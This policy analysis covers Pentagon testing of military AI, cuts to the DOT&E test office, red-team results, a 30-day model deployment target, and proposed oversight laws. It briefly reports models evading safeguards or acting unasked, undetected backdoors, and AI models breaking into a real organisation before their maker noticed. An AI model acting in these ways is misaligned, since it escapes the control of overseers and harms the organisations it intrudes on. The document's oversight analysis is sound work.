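### Who accepts the remaining risk

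Someone with the authority to say no has to accept the remaining risk. For the unarmed drone, that responsibility could be split awkwardly. The official who authorizes its software accepts the security risk of running it on a network, while the officials who field the drone judge whether it performs well enough. Each could regard painted trucks as the other's problem. The British policy, JSP 936, is clearer about ethical risk because more serious cases go to more senior people.

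A useful acceptance would name the version tested, the attacks that worked and the conditions of use. It should also have an expiry date, and officials should revisit the decision sooner if there is a new model or an incident in the field. Otherwise an official's approval could remain in force for several years after the model it covered was replaced.

DOT&E describes one decision made in a sensible order. The 16th Air Force asked DOT&E to assess the risks of a new system for supplying computer services before the Air Force extended it from a few bases to the whole department. The 16th Air Force's commander saw the assessment while he could still refuse the expansion, and he approved it. DOT&E did not publish the risks in its annual report, so outsiders can't judge whether he was right to accept them.

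### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

A programme's managers want to finish it and the vendor wants to be paid, so neither is an ideal judge of a red team's findings. Congress established the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to provide an outside view. The office approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and reports on the results to Congress and the Secretary of Defense.

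On May 27, 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its civilian staff. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, he expected to save $300 million a year and argued that the existing arrangement slowed delivery of the best systems to the military. The number of civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30.

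One argument for less central oversight is that the services have their own test organisations, and a second office that repeats their work causes delay. DOT&E itself now wants to reduce or eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, partly because faults are cheaper to fix when testers find them early. But if more of the evidence comes from the contractor, DOT&E will need more time and expertise to check it.

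GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, reports that after the cuts, the office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure rooms made classified work harder. The officers also worried that the services could avoid some operational and live-fire tests by using the middle-tier pathway, a faster route for developing and fielding weapons.

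The office's workload per person clearly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Breaking Defense reports that the oversight list had 173 programmes in May 2025 and that the office later removed 90, for reasons that included cancellations, mergers and decisions that a programme no longer needed oversight. DOT&E, however, gives 173 as the number on September 30, after Hegseth's order. If the list shrank from 173 to 83, the number of programmes per civilian employee rose from 1.6 to 2.8. If it shrank from 263 to 173, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.8. Both calculations leave out military staff and count administrators, so they are only rough estimates.

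The officers told GAO that the cuts increase the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They have an obvious interest in their office's size, and they were describing a risk rather than a known case of the cuts letting a faulty weapon reach soldiers. Their warning is still plausible, and such cases would be hard to count because nobody would have documented the shortfalls.

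In a letter to congressional committees, GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes. It also asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the department needs its own store of test data instead of one that a contractor manages. GAO noted that the office was still analysing its workforce and workload in June 2026.

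DOT&E might never have put the surveillance drone on its oversight list anyway. It selects programmes that are expensive, interest Congress or senior officials, or provide an important combat capability. A modest unarmed drone might meet none of these criteria, leaving its testing to the Army.

### What the office's red teams found

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, DOT&E judged that six of the 12 systems it assessed could survive enemy attack, two partly could and four could not, mainly because of weaknesses to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years, it had judged only 30% of 132 systems survivable. The 2025 sample is too small to show that the rate has improved, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. In ten of its 28 evaluation reports, the office lacked the data for a full assessment. A recurring limitation was that testers weren't allowed to attack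 certain networks or subsystems.

A separate programme within the office supported more than 70 cyber assessments, many of them during exercises. DOT&E observed that red teams are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. Defences may have improved, but teams that had fallen behind real attackers would have the same difficulty, and the office wants the teams to have more people, training and resources. The observation alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Commanders allowed only controlled, low-impact effects during exercises, which probably made attacks look less damaging than they could be.

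Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them. DOT&E attributes the increase to embedded defenders and prepared responses, and so considers it an improvement. Elsewhere, teams testing physical security carried out nine missions and found weaknesses at several facilities that gave access to the networks inside, so an enemy who wanted a model's weights might find it easier to enter a building than to break through a firewall.

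For AI, the office describes preparations more than results. In October 2024 it took part in an event that paired attacking and defending AI systems, and it hosted three working groups on methods and tools. Its annual report gives no attack success rates for military AI.

Section 1507 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 protects certain red teams that support operational tests by requiring the Secretary to certify specified facts to Congress before eliminating them. DOT&E's annual report refers to a different section 1507, from the act for fiscal year 2024, which called for a review and plan for the department's cyber red teams.

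The 2026 provision matters because Hegseth's order spared functions that a statute requires, and his Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements. However, a certification requirement isn't a permanent ban, and it doesn't fill a team's vacancies or replace the officer who used to read its reports.

### Thirty days to deploy a new model

Under the January 2026 AI strategy, the department wants to be able to deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* describes this as a primary criterion for future purchases. The strategy's order to remove "blockers" in testing also encourages speed, as does the department's instruction to treat delay in approving counter-drone weapons as an operational risk.

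The criterion concerns how quickly a vendor can deliver and integrate a model. It doesn't by itself require an official to use every new model on day 30. But an official who takes 90 days will have to explain why, so this table shows what testers could do in the time available, using assumed rates.

| Retest | Time needed | Possible in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Run 4,670 stored prompts at 10 seconds each | 13 hours | Yes |
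| Have ten clinicians read 1,094 flagged answers at five minutes each | About nine hours per clinician | Yes |
| Have each analyst write 200 reports with the new model at 20 minutes each | More than eight working days | Yes |
| Fly the drone 40 times, half of them under attack, at two flights a day | 20 days of good weather | Barely |
| Fly 280 attacked missions, half before a repair and half after it, at two a day | 140 days | No |
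| Run a full exercise like SABER's | Nine months | No |

The stored prompts are the quickest to run, but they don't show how the new model would do against attacks designed for it. A three-week trial with analysts can show whether they write better reports with the new model, but not whether they will stop checking its drafts after three months. Testers can't rule out a backdoor, however long they test.

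Test schedules also need to leave time after the last test. If a red team finds a fault on day 28 of a 30-day schedule, engineers have to fix it, testers have to retest the fix, and an official has to accept any remaining risk, all within two days.

If an update changes only the language model, earlier tests of the radio link and the vision model may still apply. It is less certain that tests of the language model's permissions still apply, because a more capable model may do more with the same access. The vendor would have to state exactly what it changed.

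The department could gain time without abandoning its target, because the 30 days start when a model is released to the public. If vendors gave government testers access 60 days earlier, the testers would have 90 days, which is still too short for a nine-month exercise. If a vendor released a new model every two months, it would replace the one under test four times before the exercise ended.

### Delay can cost lives too

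Suppose an enemy sends 100 drones a month at a base. The current defence model lets 20 through, and a new one would let only 10 through. Waiting a month for more tests therefore means 10 more hits on the base.

The new model might also have a hidden flaw that lets 60 drones through each month. If the probability of this is p, the expected number of hits in the first month is 10 + 50p if the base deploys the model immediately and 20 if it waits. The two are equal when p is 20%. A commander who thinks a flaw is less likely than that can expect fewer hits by deploying immediately, even if a month of testing would certainly find the flaw.

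The answer changes if the current model is nearly as good or if the flaw goes unnoticed for a long time. If the current model lets only 11 drones through, waiting leads to only one extra hit, and the break-even probability falls to 2%. With the original figures, a flaw that went unnoticed for six months would cause 300 extra hits, so the break-even probability would be about 3%.

The case for speed is therefore strong when soldiers are dying for lack of the new system, and weak when the new model fills in travel forms slightly better than the old one. A single 30-day target doesn't reflect that difference. The calculation also gives every hit equal weight, which would be wrong for a fault that leads to attacks on civilians.

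### Testing before and after deployment

The main argument for continuous testing is that finding faults quickly makes early deployment safer. Testers would start before release, give the model to a small group of users first, and keep attacking it after wider deployment. DOT&E wants programmes to build diagnostics into software and collect data throughout a system's life. According to Holland & Knight, the officials who manage groups of programmes must set money aside for rapid upgrades that fit with continuous testing, starting with the budget for fiscal year 2028.

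A small first group of users can find common faults. One percent of the 1.7 million people who have used GenAI.mil is 17,000. If each had one conversation a day and the model made a serious error in one conversation in 1,000, the group would see about 17 errors a day, though somebody would still have to recognise them. The group might also miss a weakness that an enemy had found, because the enemy could wait until the whole military was using the model before exploiting it.

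The department also needs to be able to return to the previous model. The contract should keep that model available, and a named official should be able to restore it without calling a meeting. Otherwise, testers could detect a fault on the first day and users could still be working with the faulty model weeks later.

Continuous testing can become an excuse to field systems early and leave the testing to soldiers. DOT&E rated the tests in ten of 26 evaluations as inadequate or only partly adequate, and one cause was a lack of operational testing before early fielding. Continuous testing also requires testers throughout a system's life, which is hard to reconcile with cutting most of a test office's civilian staff.

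### Proposals in Congress

MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes two proposals in the committee's NDAA for fiscal year 2027 that deal with these problems. One would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to operation. The other would create a framework to speed up the security authorization and deployment of models on the department's shared AI platforms.

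With a shared record of incidents, the Navy could learn about a weakness the Army had found in a model they both use. The record would need careful rules, because programmes that test thoroughly would report more faults and might look worse than those that hardly test. An enemy would also have strong reason to steal the record, because it would list ways to defeat American AI.

The House passed its bill, including the incident programme, by 219 votes to 206 on July 22, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It is unconfirmed whether the rapid-deployment framework remained in the bill. The Senate committee's version has different priorities. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that it would set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and standardise the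 process that leads to security authorization.

Neither version was law in early December. The Senate had failed to open debate in July. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reports that on December 3, Majority Leader John Thune took the first step towards a vote on a package that might combine the NDAA with government funding. Negotiators were still deciding, among other things, whether to cut off money for the war with Iran, and government funding was due to run out on December 11. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) adds that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. They can write their own bill if the current Congress doesn't finish this one.

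*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate Senate bill by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. The bill would require companies that supply the models and have AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions, to disclose who can access their model weights, suspected security incidents, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked.

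Companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. They would have seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour after finding it to be material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. If the military deployed a new model 30 days after one certificate, it could wait another 60 days for the next, although the seven-day rule would still apply.

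These deadlines depend on a company noticing the problem. Anthropic's models broke into a real organisation about three months before Anthropic found out, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay. The bill would rely mainly on companies' accounts of their own models, so the department would still need its own testers to check them. Vincent described the bill as a proposal on October 8, and news coverage had reported no vote on it by early December.
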